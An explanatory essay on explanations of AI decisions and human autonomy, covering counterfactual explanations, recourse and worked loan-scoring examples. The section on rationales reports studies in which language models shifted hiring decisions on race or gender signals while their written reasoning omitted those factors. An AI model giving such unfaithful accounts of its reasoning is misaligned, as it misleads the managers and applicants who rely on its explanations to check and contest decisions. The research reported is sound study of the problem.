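# Explanations of AI decisions and human freedom of action

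## What AI explanations are and what freedom of action means

Banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to recommend decisions that a member of staff then makes. The inner workings of these systems are hard to follow because a modern model can contain millions of connected variables, and a list of them would not help an ordinary reader. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to produce explanations, which are statements or displays that show a person why the system gave a particular result. Some laws require these explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that explanations should help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result next time.

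All three aims concern what a person does next, so an explanation may also affect which actions people consider and how free they feel to choose among them.

Take a woman who applies for a loan and gets a refusal from an automated scoring system. She is an affected person, meaning someone about whom an automated or AI-assisted system has produced a decision. Take also a manager with a post to fill, who receives an AI recommendation to interview one candidate and pass over another. He is a deciding user, someone who receives an AI recommendation and makes the final decision. The applicant has no say in the decision itself, so her freedom lies in what she does afterwards: reapply, complain, try another lender, drop the plan. The manager's freedom lies in the decision. (The candidates in front of him are affected people too, though they may never see the explanation he sees.)

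### Four kinds of explanation

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the system to give another result. Wachter and colleagues define it with a template: the system returned score *p* because the variables *V* had the values *v*; if *V* had instead had the values *v′*, and everything else had stayed the same, it would have returned score *p′*. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The explanation describes how the result depends on facts about her, but not how the model works internally.

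A principal-reason explanation is a short list of the factors that counted most against a person. Lenders in the United States have long sent such lists to people they turn down, usually with no more than four reasons. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two methods that the official guidance suggests for choosing them. A lender can compare the applicant on each factor with the average for those who passed at or slightly above the minimum score, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she falls furthest below it. Neither method identifies what would have got her approved. The list can therefore include something she cannot change, and it need not show how large a change would help, or even in which direction. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" as a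 reason without further detail.

Feature attribution shows how much each input pushed the result one way or the other, often as bars or signed numbers. One common approach fits a simple model that approximates the complicated one for cases similar to the one being explained, then shows the simple model's weights.

A rationale gives reasons in ordinary language alongside a recommendation. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now often write them.

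The refusal for insufficient income in the table comes from the sample form attached to the US credit rules. The other sentences are inventions.

| Kind of explanation | What the applicant might read | What the manager might read |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan." | "With two more years in sales, this candidate would have made the shortlist." |
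| Principal-reason | "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested." | "Main factors against this candidate: short time in last post, no sales experience." |
| Feature attribution | "Income lowered your score a lot, existing debt lowered it a little, and your repayment history raised it." | "Sales experience raised this candidate's score most; a gap between jobs lowered it." |
| Rationale | "Your budget leaves little room for new repayments, so a loan now could put you under strain." | "This candidate has run a team like yours and should settle in quickly." |

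### Selection

Each of these sentences could be true, and so could many others about the same decision. A smaller loan, less debt, or some combination of modest changes might also have turned the applicant's refusal into an approval. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that one decision usually has several counterfactuals, and that the one describing the smallest change may not be the most helpful.

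Human explanations are selective too. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) reviewed work from philosophy and psychology and found that people rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a sometimes infinite number, and cognitive biases influence their choice. Barocas and colleagues add a practical reason to keep explanations short, since a model may use so many inputs that proposing changes to all of them would overwhelm the reader. Even a feature attribution that covers every input is selective, because it shows how much each input counted in this case but not what the person could do about it. A criticism that an explanation leaves things out therefore also needs to address which things are missing and what the reader does as a result.

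### What a rationale reports

A language model can also produce a fluent rationale that had little influence on its output. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

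Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen CVs that differed only in signals of the candidate's race or gender. When the instructions included realistic details, such as a description of the company or a demand to accept only the top tenth of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White candidates and of women over men. One test examined 63 CVs on which a reasoning model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had changed its decision when the demographic signal changed. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases, so a hiring manager reading it would not have learned from it that either had affected the decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) extended the search to loan approvals and university admissions, looking for any factor that shifts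 a model's decisions but is mostly absent from its stated reasoning, and found such factors in hiring as well.

It would be a mistake to conclude that rationales are empty. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. They put 18 models through 7,000 pairs of cases on matters such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. A second model guessed each new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

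(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean that the explanations mislead. The models scored between 11% and 37%, but between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. The predictors were also language models, so the study did not measure how well a manager would do with the same text.

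*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical. It calls models' explanations of themselves "questionably faithful" and notes that asking a model for an explanation can make its answers worse. On balance, a rationale gives some information about how the model decides, but neither the manager nor the applicant can safely treat it as a record of how the model reached the result.

### Four ways to be less free

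Autonomy is the capacity to decide and act on one's own reasons and values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes it as "the capacity to be one's own person", with motives that are not the product of manipulation or distortion. Autonomy also depends on a person's circumstances. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, treats a suitable option set as one of the conditions of autonomy. An option set is the courses of action open to a person, whether or not the person notices them or feels free to take them.

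Questionnaires measure perceived autonomy, which is how far people report that a decision is theirs and under their control. Adenuga and Dodge (2023), in *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency*, point out that there is no direct measure of the agency a user actually had, and that researchers use self-reports instead.

Researchers often fail to distinguish these ideas. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers on how people interact with computers and found an explicit definition of autonomy or agency in only 58. Some of the papers used the terms to mean making the decision oneself, while others used them to mean getting an outcome that fits one's values, whoever made the decision.

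So when someone says that an explanation leaves people less free, the claim could be any of these:

- Fewer options are open. The manager's software lets him confirm the recommended candidate and nothing else.
- The person notices fewer options. The applicant reads about her income and never thinks to ask for a smaller loan, which the lender would have granted.
- Something steers the person among the options. The manager considers both candidates, but leans towards the one whose strengths the rationale describes at length.
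- The person feels less ownership of the decision. The manager picks the candidate he would have picked anyway, and feels that he has only signed off the machine's choice.

An explanation is only words or a picture, so it seldom removes an option by itself. The software or institution around it usually does that. The other three effects can all happen without changing which options are available.

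Feeling and fact can also part company. Adenuga and Dodge mention pedestrian-crossing buttons as controls that can give an illusion of agency, and cite an experiment in which social media users felt more satisfied when they had controls, whether or not the controls worked. Bennett and colleagues describe two studies in which electrical stimulation moved people's muscles before they could respond themselves. With a slight delay, still ahead of the person's own response, people felt more strongly that the action was theirs. (The review also remarks, a little puzzlingly given that example, that actual and felt autonomy did not diverge in practice in the cases it discusses. It is safer to treat a split as something to check for in each setting than as the rule.)

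In the experiment reported in *Give Me a Choice* (2024), people who worked with an AI system and could choose between two actions reported more autonomy and found the task more meaningful than people who could select only one did. The paper also discusses an earlier finding that restricting users' choices can make the joint decisions of people and AI more accurate.

Different methods detect different effects. Formal analysis can identify which options an explanation mentions and which it omits. An experiment that compares choices with and without an explanation can detect steering, and may also show which options people overlooked if it records what they considered. A questionnaire measures little beyond whether people feel the decision was their own. Managers' reports that they felt fully in charge do not show that the rationale had no effect on their choices, and managers whose choices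 it did change may not have minded.

### Nudges, reactance and overreliance

A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes behaviour without removing options or changing incentives much. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts nudges with boosts, which build up people's own ability to decide. Franklin suggests that an attribution for a single case works more like a nudge and a counterfactual explanation more like a boost, but offers this as a hypothesis for experiments to test. The meaning of "autonomy" can be unclear in this work. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) reports that explanations deliberately slanted to guide users made their decisions more autonomous, which is hard to make sense of if autonomy means freedom from steering.

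Reactance is the urge to resist that people feel when they think their freedom is threatened. It could lead the manager to reject a good candidate because the system seemed to be pushing her. *Choice freedom* describes a similar but milder reaction in consumers, who find restrictions on their choices frustrating and become wary of them.

Overreliance means following an AI recommendation when it is wrong. By this definition, a manager who accepts a correct recommendation with little or no thought has not over-relied on it. Researchers therefore need to know the right answer before they can call something overreliance, and the right answer is easier to establish for X-rays than for job candidates.

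### The worry and the hope

An explanation meant to help people act may narrow what they feel free to do. If it names one path, the applicant may pay less attention to the others. If it attaches reasons to a recommendation, the manager may give the recommendation more weight than it deserves, or feel that the decision was never really his. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in the applicant's case, because a lender that wants to respect her autonomy must first decide for her which facts deserve her attention.

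The opposite hope is that explanations give people back some control. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that an opaque system may undermine autonomy even when it is reliable and fair, because it hides how people could affect its results. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines, records the expectation that transparency will promote freedom and autonomy. Some members of the public appear to share this expectation. One participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) called a credit-scoring system that gave no explanations "too authoritarian". On this view, the applicant who learns why the lender refused her can change her circumstances or dispute the decision, and the manager who sees the system's reasons can check them against what he knows and overrule it.

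## The argument that explanations give people more control

### Planning around other people's decisions

The applicant may want her loan for a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support her family. A refusal then upsets the whole plan, and it is hard to make a new one without knowing what would get a different answer. Bram Vaassen builds a case for explanations on this dependence in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*. It comes down to five steps:

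1. To be autonomous, people must be able to shape their lives by their own goals, and that takes planning.
2. Decisions about jobs, university places or insurance can make or break their plans.
3. People can plan for such a decision only if they know what affects it.
4. An opaque system keeps that knowledge from them.
5. An opaque system that makes life-changing decisions therefore undermines their autonomy, and explaining its results helps to restore it.

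Step 4 is true by definition, because Vaassen calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that they cannot grasp what causes its results. Roughly, a factor counts as a cause if the result changes when that factor changes and the other causes stay fixed. The argument therefore depends on the claims that autonomy requires planning and that planning requires causal knowledge.

To separate this concern from worries about error or bias, Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a system that selects all government employees from a questionnaire. It picks better candidates than any alternative, the government takes responsibility for its mistakes, and rejected applicants can ask for a second assessment by other means. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers. A student who hopes for a government job cannot tell whether to work on her grades or apply for an exchange programme, or how much else in her life to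 give up for the goal. A more accurate system or a better appeals process would not help her decide.

The student has not applied yet, so a notice after a refusal would come too late for her. She needs to know in advance what would happen if she applied with different records. A counterfactual explanation has the right form, but an explanation of a single case is not enough. Vaassen wants explanations to show patterns that hold across many applicants, such as that people without a degree almost never succeed. Vaassen also wants them to give a choice of routes to success, because the easiest change for one person may not be possible for another. The argument leaves open whether anyone can supply such a range of information in practice.

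People often plan with partial knowledge, and human hiring committees are hard to read too. Vaassen accepts that the argument also applies to these committees. Openness also has a drawback. If students learned that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, they would join to get the job, and membership would become a less reliable sign of the skills the clubs teach.

### Being able to reverse a decision

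Long plans also need some assurance that a setback will not be final. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, look for this assurance in recourse, a person's ability to get an unfavourable decision reversed by changing things within her power. (They also use the word for appeals against decisions based on wrong data.) They borrow the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a modally robust good, which delivers some benefit across a range of possible circumstances as well as the actual ones. Friendship is an example, because a friend supports you now and would still do so if your luck changed.

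Recourse is robust in the same way. A woman who has never been refused a loan still benefits from it, because she can make plans that depend on credit without fearing that one refusal would end them. Recourse also gives her a reason to trust the institutions she depends on. The paper adds a Kantian argument to the one based on Pettit: human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life, and both require long-term planning.

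Venkatasubramanian and Alfano point out that people can understand how a system decided and still have no recourse. To give them control, the explanation has to identify changes they can make, and the institution has to honour those changes. Suppose a student learns the grade average she needs to enter a computer science course and spends a year retaking classes, but the threshold rises in the meantime. They suggest that such advice should stay valid indefinitely or carry an expiry date. They also want it to cover mistakes in the data by telling people how to appeal if they already meet the conditions, and how long they have to meet them if they don't.

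Routes to a favorable decision can also conflict. Research universities may tell an unsuccessful academic to publish more, while teaching colleges tell the same person to stop publishing and teach. Each piece of advice is sound, but the academic can't follow both.

The paper takes seriously the objection that recourse adds to the burdens of people who already have the least time and money, and that they are then blamed if they don't use it. A would-be pilot with poor eyesight gains little from hearing that risky surgery would qualify her. In such cases, the paper recommends that the notice say the route is probably too onerous. It also argues that recourse already exists but is unequally shared. For example, a wealthy driver can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled. This inequality is a good reason to make recourse more widely available, though a written explanation is a poor substitute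 for a lawyer.

### Answering back

Planning and recourse both take the rules as given. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends a broader interest called informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to meet the rules, have a say in what they are, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. This interest is important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. It would be less pressing if banks used many different credit-scoring models, because no single set of criteria would matter so much.

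Vredenburgh argues that people need two kinds of explanation. They need causal explanations to meet the rules. These give the relevant rule and what generally brings about the outcome it is meant to secure. For a loan, a causal explanation would include what makes borrowers more likely to repay. The sentence about an income of £45,000 does not explain this, since it describes how one model would have scored one applicant. People also need normative explanations to influence or challenge the rules. These give the rule and the main reasons for having it or for applying it in this case.

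The case of Kyle Behm shows why people need to know the reasons for using a factor in a decision. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs that required personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants, without a lawyer for a father, would need to know why the employer thinks the test is relevant before they could judge whether to object. A principal-reason explanation or a feature attribution would show that a factor counted, but not why it should.

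Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and agency*, also ask for reasons, but to support what they call deliberative agency, the ability to reach judgments and make plans based on one's own reasons. They distinguish two meanings of "why". A patient who asks why she should have surgery wants to know what the surgery is for, and an account of how the recommendation was produced would not answer her. She is owed an answer whether a doctor or a machine made the diagnosis, if the matter is important to her life and some person or institution is responsible for informing her. A driver who did not hear about a blocked roundabout does not meet both conditions and so is not owed an explanation.

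Some who make this argument compare withholding an explanation with lying. If a borrower falsely promises to repay, the lender agrees to a loan but ends up making a gift she never chose to make. In their view, a patient who is given no usable reasons for a decision is in a similar position. The comparison is somewhat too strong, because the patient knows that she is missing something and can ask another doctor, while the lender doesn't know that she is being deceived.

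This argument applies more easily than the others to users who make the decision themselves. The manager needs reasons he can weigh against what he already knows. He does not need recourse, since he can choose the other candidate.

### Actionable, or only true and understood?

All of these arguments require the explanation to be true. Vredenburgh notes that people who act on a false explanation change their behaviour without getting closer to their goals. But a true explanation can still be useless. Vaassen imagines a rejected applicant who is accurately told which numbered nodes in the system switched on, but can't do anything with that information.

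It is less clear whether a person must also be able to act on the explanation. Rubel, Castro and Pham discuss the case of Carmen Arroyo in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*. Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. Her apartment complex refused him because an automated background check reported a disqualifying criminal record. The report gave no details of the record, and Mikhail had no convictions. By the time Arroyo learned the basis for the refusal, it was too late to do anything meaningful about it.

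Rubel and colleagues argue that Arroyo still had a claim to know. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand one's situation and decide what to make of it. Practical agency may require technical detail about how to correct a record. For cognitive agency, it might be enough for Arroyo to learn that an automated system made the check without taking her son's condition into account.

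An explanation can affect what someone does even if it offers no way to reverse the decision. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, gives the example of a person whom an insurer rejects because of an existing illness. She cannot change the illness, but she can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. So "actionable" can mean that an explanation helps someone overturn the decision, as recourse requires, or only that it helps them decide what to do next, which is all that Vaassen's planner and the patient considering surgery need. Arroyo would have a claim to understand what happened even if the explanation did neither.

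People may need outside help to understand a decision. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, and a detailed one may be too hard to use. To address this dilemma, Vredenburgh proposes giving people a general description of the rules and free access to experts. When Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants received notices that read "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to tell them which signature was missing. Sometimes a general description of the rules is enough. An Australian system sent mistaken welfare debt notices because it calculated debts as if people earned their income evenly across the year. Once campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could contest their notices without an explanation of their individual cases.

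### Can anyone supply the reasons?

Taylor objects that automated systems may be unable to provide the explanations these arguments require. With a complex model, the factors that made the difference may be impossible to identify reliably. Even if they can be identified, a loan applicant may need to know why a factor counted. A short loan history could matter because it is evidence of how responsibly she borrows, or because it correlates with being less affluent, and she would have more cause to complain about the second. But an automated system has no reasons of its own, and Taylor thinks asking for them is as misguided as asking a cloud why it rained. The alternative is to judge such systems by their outcomes, for example whether they consistently favour the rich.

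Vaassen argues that researchers can infer which factors affect a system's decisions by varying its inputs and recording its outputs, without examining its internal workings. With this method, researchers may mistake a correlation for a cause, so its reliability needs testing in each setting.

Jongepier and Keymolen would ask for reasons from the people who built the system or chose to use it. Taylor replies that companies often keep their reasons secret, but laws can change that policy. The harder case is a model that has learned from data to count length of residence against people. The bank can say that it uses the model because it predicts who will repay, but it may not know why length of residence helps with the prediction, and then it has no further reasons to give. Vredenburgh would forbid opaque systems that impose serious harms or withhold entitlements if people have no chance to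 learn how to meet the rules, but would accept more abstract explanations for systems that hand out benefits.

A language model's stated reasons do not fill this gap. Jongepier and Keymolen wrote in 2022 that a machine giving patients reasons as good as a person's was science fiction. Models now write reasons fluently, but Karvonen and Marks's experiment with CVs showed that those reasons can leave out a factor that changed the decision.

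Robbins raises a different objection, that an explanation helps only if we already know which considerations are acceptable, and if we know that, we could program them in and would not need machine learning. This conclusion does not seem to follow, because a hospital may know that age and blood pressure are proper grounds for a decision without knowing how much weight to give each.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, concedes that current methods do not explain AI systems well enough, and proposes that people explain the final decision instead. The AI would support the manager in some way other than proposing a verdict for him to check, and the manager would give his own grounds for rejecting a candidate. Buijsman also argues that accurate systems are not enough to secure good outcomes, citing a study in which 181 recruiters did worse with a more accurate AI system than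 with a less accurate one because they put in less effort. The proposal depends on the manager's grounds being real, since the candidate learns little if the manager follows the system and finds reasons afterwards.

Other critics accept that explanations can help but deny that there is a general right to them. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that cases where only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision are too rare to support such a right. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that when the criteria for a good decision are not known in advance, requiring explanations that people can rely on and check makes the decisions less accurate. On this view, self-advocacy alone cannot justify a general right, though legality, fairness or trust may justify explanations in particular cases. If these critics are right, institutions have less of a duty to explain,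 but a good explanation still gives the person who receives it more control.

### A choice that stays the person's own

Vaassen defends transparency only as a means to autonomy, and the others also value explanations for what they enable people to do. In all these arguments, the explanation must therefore inform a choice that remains the person's own. This is why Vaassen wants applicants to have several routes, and why Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would let the would-be pilot decide whether surgery is worth it. Vredenburgh wants free experts partly so that dealing with institutions does not keep people from their other plans, and Jongepier and Keymolen insist that advice must be free of manipulation.

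An explanation can be true, clear and actionable and still fail this condition. The applicant might take an evening job she dislikes to reach the income given in the explanation, because she doesn't know that she could already get a smaller loan, which she would have preferred.

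## How a counterfactual explanation selects which options to mention

The lender's method of producing explanations determines whether the applicant hears about the smaller loan. For a counterfactual explanation, a program usually searches for the smallest change to her data that would turn the refusal into an approval, and the explanation describes that change. The way the program measures "smallest" determines which change she reads about.

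### The search

Wachter and colleagues treat the search as a minimisation problem. Call the applicant's record x. It holds one number for each feature, which is an input to the model such as income or debt. The model gives the record a score f(x), and she needs a score of y′. The program looks for a new record x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises records that miss the required score, and d measures how far the new record is from the old one. The program solves the problem with a larger λ each time, until the new record's score is close enough to the required one.

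Distance is hard to define because features come in different units. A change of one is trivial for income in pounds but large for years in a job. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much that feature varies among the people in the data. The MAD of income is the median of the distances between each person's income and the median income. If five customers earn £20,000, £30,000, £40,000, £60,000 and £100,000, the median is £40,000 and the distances are £20,000, £10,000, zero, £20,000 and £60,000, so the MAD is £20,000. It would still be £20,000 if the richest customer earned £1 million.

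The distance is the sum of these scaled changes over all the features k:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

A counterfactual explanation chosen to minimize the sum of absolute changes, called the L1 distance, tends to change only one or two features, which makes it easier to understand. Minimizing the sum of squared changes instead tends to spread small adjustments over every feature.

Wachter and colleagues show how much this choice matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. The network predicted below-average results for a student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. The researchers used three distance measures to find what would have produced an average prediction for this student. Unscaled squared distances gave a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible on a scale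 that normally ends at about 4, and an exam score of 20.6. Scaled squared distances gave a grade average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. The L1 distance with MAD gave an exam score of 34.9 and left the grade average unchanged.

For the two Black students among the five examples, the explanation also included being white, which is evidence that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that omits race does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the ways the result depends on the data.

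### A worked example

An invented loan formula shows what the distance can do to an applicant's choices. Income and debt are in thousands of pounds:

score = 0.5 × income + 2 × years in current job − 0.4 × debt

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 30. The applicant earns £50,000, has two years in her job and owes £10,000. Her income gives her 25 points, her time in the job adds four and her debt subtracts four, so she scores 25 and the lender refuses her. An extra £10,000 of income would add the five points she needs, and so would another two and a half years in the job. Clearing all her debt would add only four points, leaving her one short.

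Suppose two lenders, A and B, use this formula but have different customers. Lender A's customers have widely varying incomes, and the MADs are £20,000 for income and two years for time in the job. The income change has a distance of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, and the change in years has a distance of 2.5 ÷ 2 = 1.25, so Lender A's explanation mentions income. Lender B's customers earn similar amounts, and the MADs are £5,000 and two and a half years. The distances are 2 for income and 1 for years, so Lender B's explanation mentions years. The applicant would get different advice from the two lenders because of how much other people's incomes and time in the job vary.

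Neither explanation mentions another of her options. If she clears her debt and waits six months, she gains four points and then one more, and reaches 30. An explanation limited to one feature cannot include this plan. Even with two features allowed, the search would still select a single change if the MAD of debt is £10,000 at both lenders, because the plan would have a distance of 1.25 at Lender A and 1.2 at Lender B. Yet an applicant with £10,000 in savings could carry out the plan in six months, while a pay rise of a fifth might be out of her reach.

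### From features to actions

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind counterfactual explanations: that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do, that the data alone can show how different features compare, that the decision does not affect the rest of the person's life, and that the model is stable and simple in certain ways.

"Earn £10,000 more" describes a change in a feature, and the applicant still has to find an action that produces it. She could look for a new job, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and these actions also affect other features. The table shows how several actions would change her score.

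| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £50,000 | 2 | £10,000 | 25 |
| Gets £10,000 more in her present job at once | £60,000 | 2 | £10,000 | 30 |
| Takes a new job that pays £10,000 more | £60,000 | 0 | £10,000 | 26 |
| Takes a new job that pays £18,000 more | £68,000 | 0 | £10,000 | 30 |
| Waits a year and gets a £6,000 raise | £56,000 | 3 | £10,000 | 30 |
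| Clears her debt | £50,000 | 2 | £0 | 29 |
| Clears her debt and waits six months | £50,000 | 2.5 | £0 | 30 |

If she follows Lender A's explanation by changing jobs, her years in the job go back to zero and she is refused again. The explanation included no warning of this because it listed only what had to change, not what had to stay the same. She may not know that the lender counts time in the job. If she waits for a raise instead, she needs a lower income than the explanation stated, because her years in the job increase while she waits. Barocas and colleagues use the same two actions to show that advice about one feature can understate or overstate the change a person needs to make.

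The usefulness of an option also depends on how long it takes. Someone who needs a loan this month cannot use advice to stay in a job for two and a half years. In other cases, waiting is the easier option. Barocas and colleagues describe a person who could qualify with either $5,000 more income or six more months in the job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait.

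The scaling is arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. By dividing by the MADs, Lender A treats a year in the job as equivalent to £10,000 of income, and Lender B treats it as equivalent to £2,000. Neither figure reflects how hard she would find each change. Barocas and colleagues suggest that it would be more sensible to measure how much money, effort or time a change would take, but this varies between people and the lender rarely knows it. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) also argues that effort is subjective and that a single formula cannot measure it for everyone.

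Even a good measure of how hard each change would be for her could mislead her about why she was refused. An explanation that names the easiest change may hide that the decision depended mostly on something she cannot change. She might then believe the result was under her control and see no reason to contest it.

She also has goals other than the loan. Barocas and colleagues imagine a man who wants a new job because it comes with better health insurance. If he followed advice to stay longer in his present job, he would find it easier to borrow but would miss out on the insurance. The search also ignores the other benefits a change can bring. A higher income would improve the applicant's life in many ways besides helping her get the loan, so she might reasonably prefer to work towards it even if Lender B's calculation treats it as a larger change.

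The model may also change before she reapplies, because lenders retrain their models as the economy and borrowers' behaviour change. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want lenders to honour the advice they give, as do Wachter and colleagues, who would have the law treat it as a promise. A model may not be monotone, meaning that an increase in something that usually helps does not always raise the score. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a model favours people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. Someone who aims for four years but applies late could miss the range. Loans also come at different interest rates, so an explanation may tell a borrower how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that a different change would get her a cheaper one.

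Barocas and colleagues argue from constructed cases, which show that such failures can happen but not how often. They call for research that follows people over time to see which changes led to approval. The objection about actions seems the most serious of the four for the applicant, because the problem it describes can make the advice fail even if the model never changes and she wants only the loan.

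### Causal recourse

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent. They defend this partly on the grounds that people can use explanations to check their records for errors, and an error in one entry need not affect the others. They add that an accurate model of how the features affect each other would be very hard to build and to explain to the public.

The connections between features matter to someone who wants to act on the explanation. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, propose searching for the action that takes the least effort rather than for the nearest record. Their method, causal recourse, uses a causal model, a set of equations for how a change in one feature affects the others. The program calculates the knock-on effects of each possible action, then checks whether the resulting record would get approval.

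In their example, a bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the applicant's bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, which gives $200,000. An ordinary counterfactual explanation would tell him to reach a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a raise would also increase his balance. The calculation has three steps:

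1. Work out what is particular to this person. Thirty per cent of his salary is $22,500, so he has $2,500 more than the savings rule predicts.
2. Apply the action. Set his salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. His balance becomes 30% of $85,000 plus his extra $2,500, which is $28,000.

The total is now $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, and he qualifies. A $10,000 raise is enough, although the ordinary explanation gave the figure as $25,000. By the measure Karimi and colleagues use, this raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

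They prove that acting on an ordinary counterfactual explanation generally produces the record it describes only if the features the person changes do not affect any others. Otherwise the advice may require more than necessary, as it does here, or fail. For example, moving a rice paddy to higher ground to improve its yield also exposes it to colder air, so the predicted yield may not improve. If the causal model is correct, the causal method never recommends a more demanding action than an ordinary explanation that works.

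Karimi and colleagues also tried the method on German credit data. A 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classed him as risky. The ordinary search found that he would qualify at the age of 38. The causal search, which took into account that a smaller loan would also have a shorter repayment period, found that he could qualify the following year by asking for $800 less. The measured effort was 42% lower. Across 50 people with unfavourable results, the ordinary recommendations required on average 39% more effort than the causal ones with one type of model and 65% more with another. These figures depend on a formula that counts ageing as effort and on causal equations that the researchers estimated from the same kind of data. The researchers did not ask any borrowers which recommendation they would prefer.

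Causal recourse addresses part of the problem with features and actions. It can show that some changes cause others, and it can separate features that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those they can change only indirectly, such as a credit score. The applicant's new job is harder to handle because it changes her income and resets her years in the job at once. Karimi and colleagues mention this kind of action but leave it for later work. Beretta argues that causal recourse must also account for time, since actions take a while to have effects and advice that ignores the delay may widen inequalities for disadvantaged groups.

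The method also needs the true causal model, which Karimi and colleagues concede people rarely know. They reply that ordinary counterfactual explanations already assume that features do not affect each other, and that this causal assumption is usually false. That is a fair reply, but a lender with a wrong causal model could still give confident advice that fails. Someone also has to choose a formula for comparing actions, and Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the range of the feature instead of its MAD. As before, the search returns only the action that scores lowest on that formula, and it ignores the applicant's other goals.

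### When many people follow the advice

If a lender sends such explanations to thousands of people, its applicants may change. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) examines how this affects the accuracy of the lender's decisions. In the paper's set-up, the most accurate model possible places its cut-off where an applicant is as likely to repay as to default. It refuses people who are more likely to default than repay, so most of its refusals are correct. The smallest change that wins approval moves these people exactly to the cut-off, just as the applicant's extra income moves her to exactly 30, and at the cut-off the model is wrong half the time.

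They prove that the error rate of such a model rises whenever some of the people it refuses follow the advice. This is easy to see if people change only their records and are no more likely to repay than before, but it also holds if each person becomes as likely to repay as others with the same record. In one example, half the applicants are good borrowers and half are bad, and the error rate without advice is about 0.1. The model refuses half of all applicants. If all of those refused really improve and move to the cut-off, the model is wrong about half of them, which contributes 0.25 to the error rate. Mistakes among people approved from the start bring the total to about 0.31. If only the records improve, everyone gets a loan, half of them default, and the error rate is 0.5.

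Fokkema and colleagues call this harmful, since a default hurts the borrower as well as the lender. However, their measure treats a wrongly refused loan and an unpaid loan as equally bad, and it leaves out the borrower's improvement. A woman whose chance of repaying rises from 10% to 50% may be better off, even though the model's decision about her has become less reliable. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions might differ if borrowers and lenders weighed errors differently. The theorem therefore shows that decisions become less accurate, but whether applicants as a group are worse off depends on how much a default hurts them and how much a loan helps them.

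The theorems cover reasonably accurate models. In experiments with census and home-loan data, advice raised the error rate in most cases, but for one model on the census data the rate fell from 0.15 to 0.05. In a third dataset, some models did worse than a rule that approves everyone, and the estimates suggested that advice might help but were too uncertain to confirm it. Fokkema and colleagues could not observe how the people in these datasets would have behaved after changing their records, so they simulated it with a separate model.

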